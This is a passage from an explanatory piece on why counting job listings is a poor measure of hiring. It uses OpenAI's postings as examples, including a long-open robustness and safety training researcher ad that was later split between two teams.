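A listing also does not necessarily correspond to one hire. Denain and Hutcheson noted that an advertisement for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten hires or none. In December OpenAI had a single listing for sales and partnerships covering 13 locations, and three listings for the same child safety engineer role, one of them in London. Counting listings would make it look as if OpenAI was hiring more people for the child safety role than for sales and partnerships.

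Companies also leave some advertisements up indefinitely. *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), from the job-board tracker FirstIn, counted 749 openings at OpenAI on 21 August. The oldest, *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training*, had been open for 3.2 years, or since about June 2023. OpenAI places the job in Safety Systems, which was new at the time. FirstIn suggests that a job open for so long is too demanding or badly paid, or that nobody accepts it. OpenAI may instead use the advertisement to collect applications continuously and may have hired many people through it, though outsiders would still see one unfilled vacancy.

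By early December that title had gone from the list, and OpenAI was advertising for a safety training researcher in Safety Systems and a frontier robustness researcher in Alignment. It had apparently divided the old job between the two teams, so anyone counting only Safety Systems would have missed the part that moved to Alignment.
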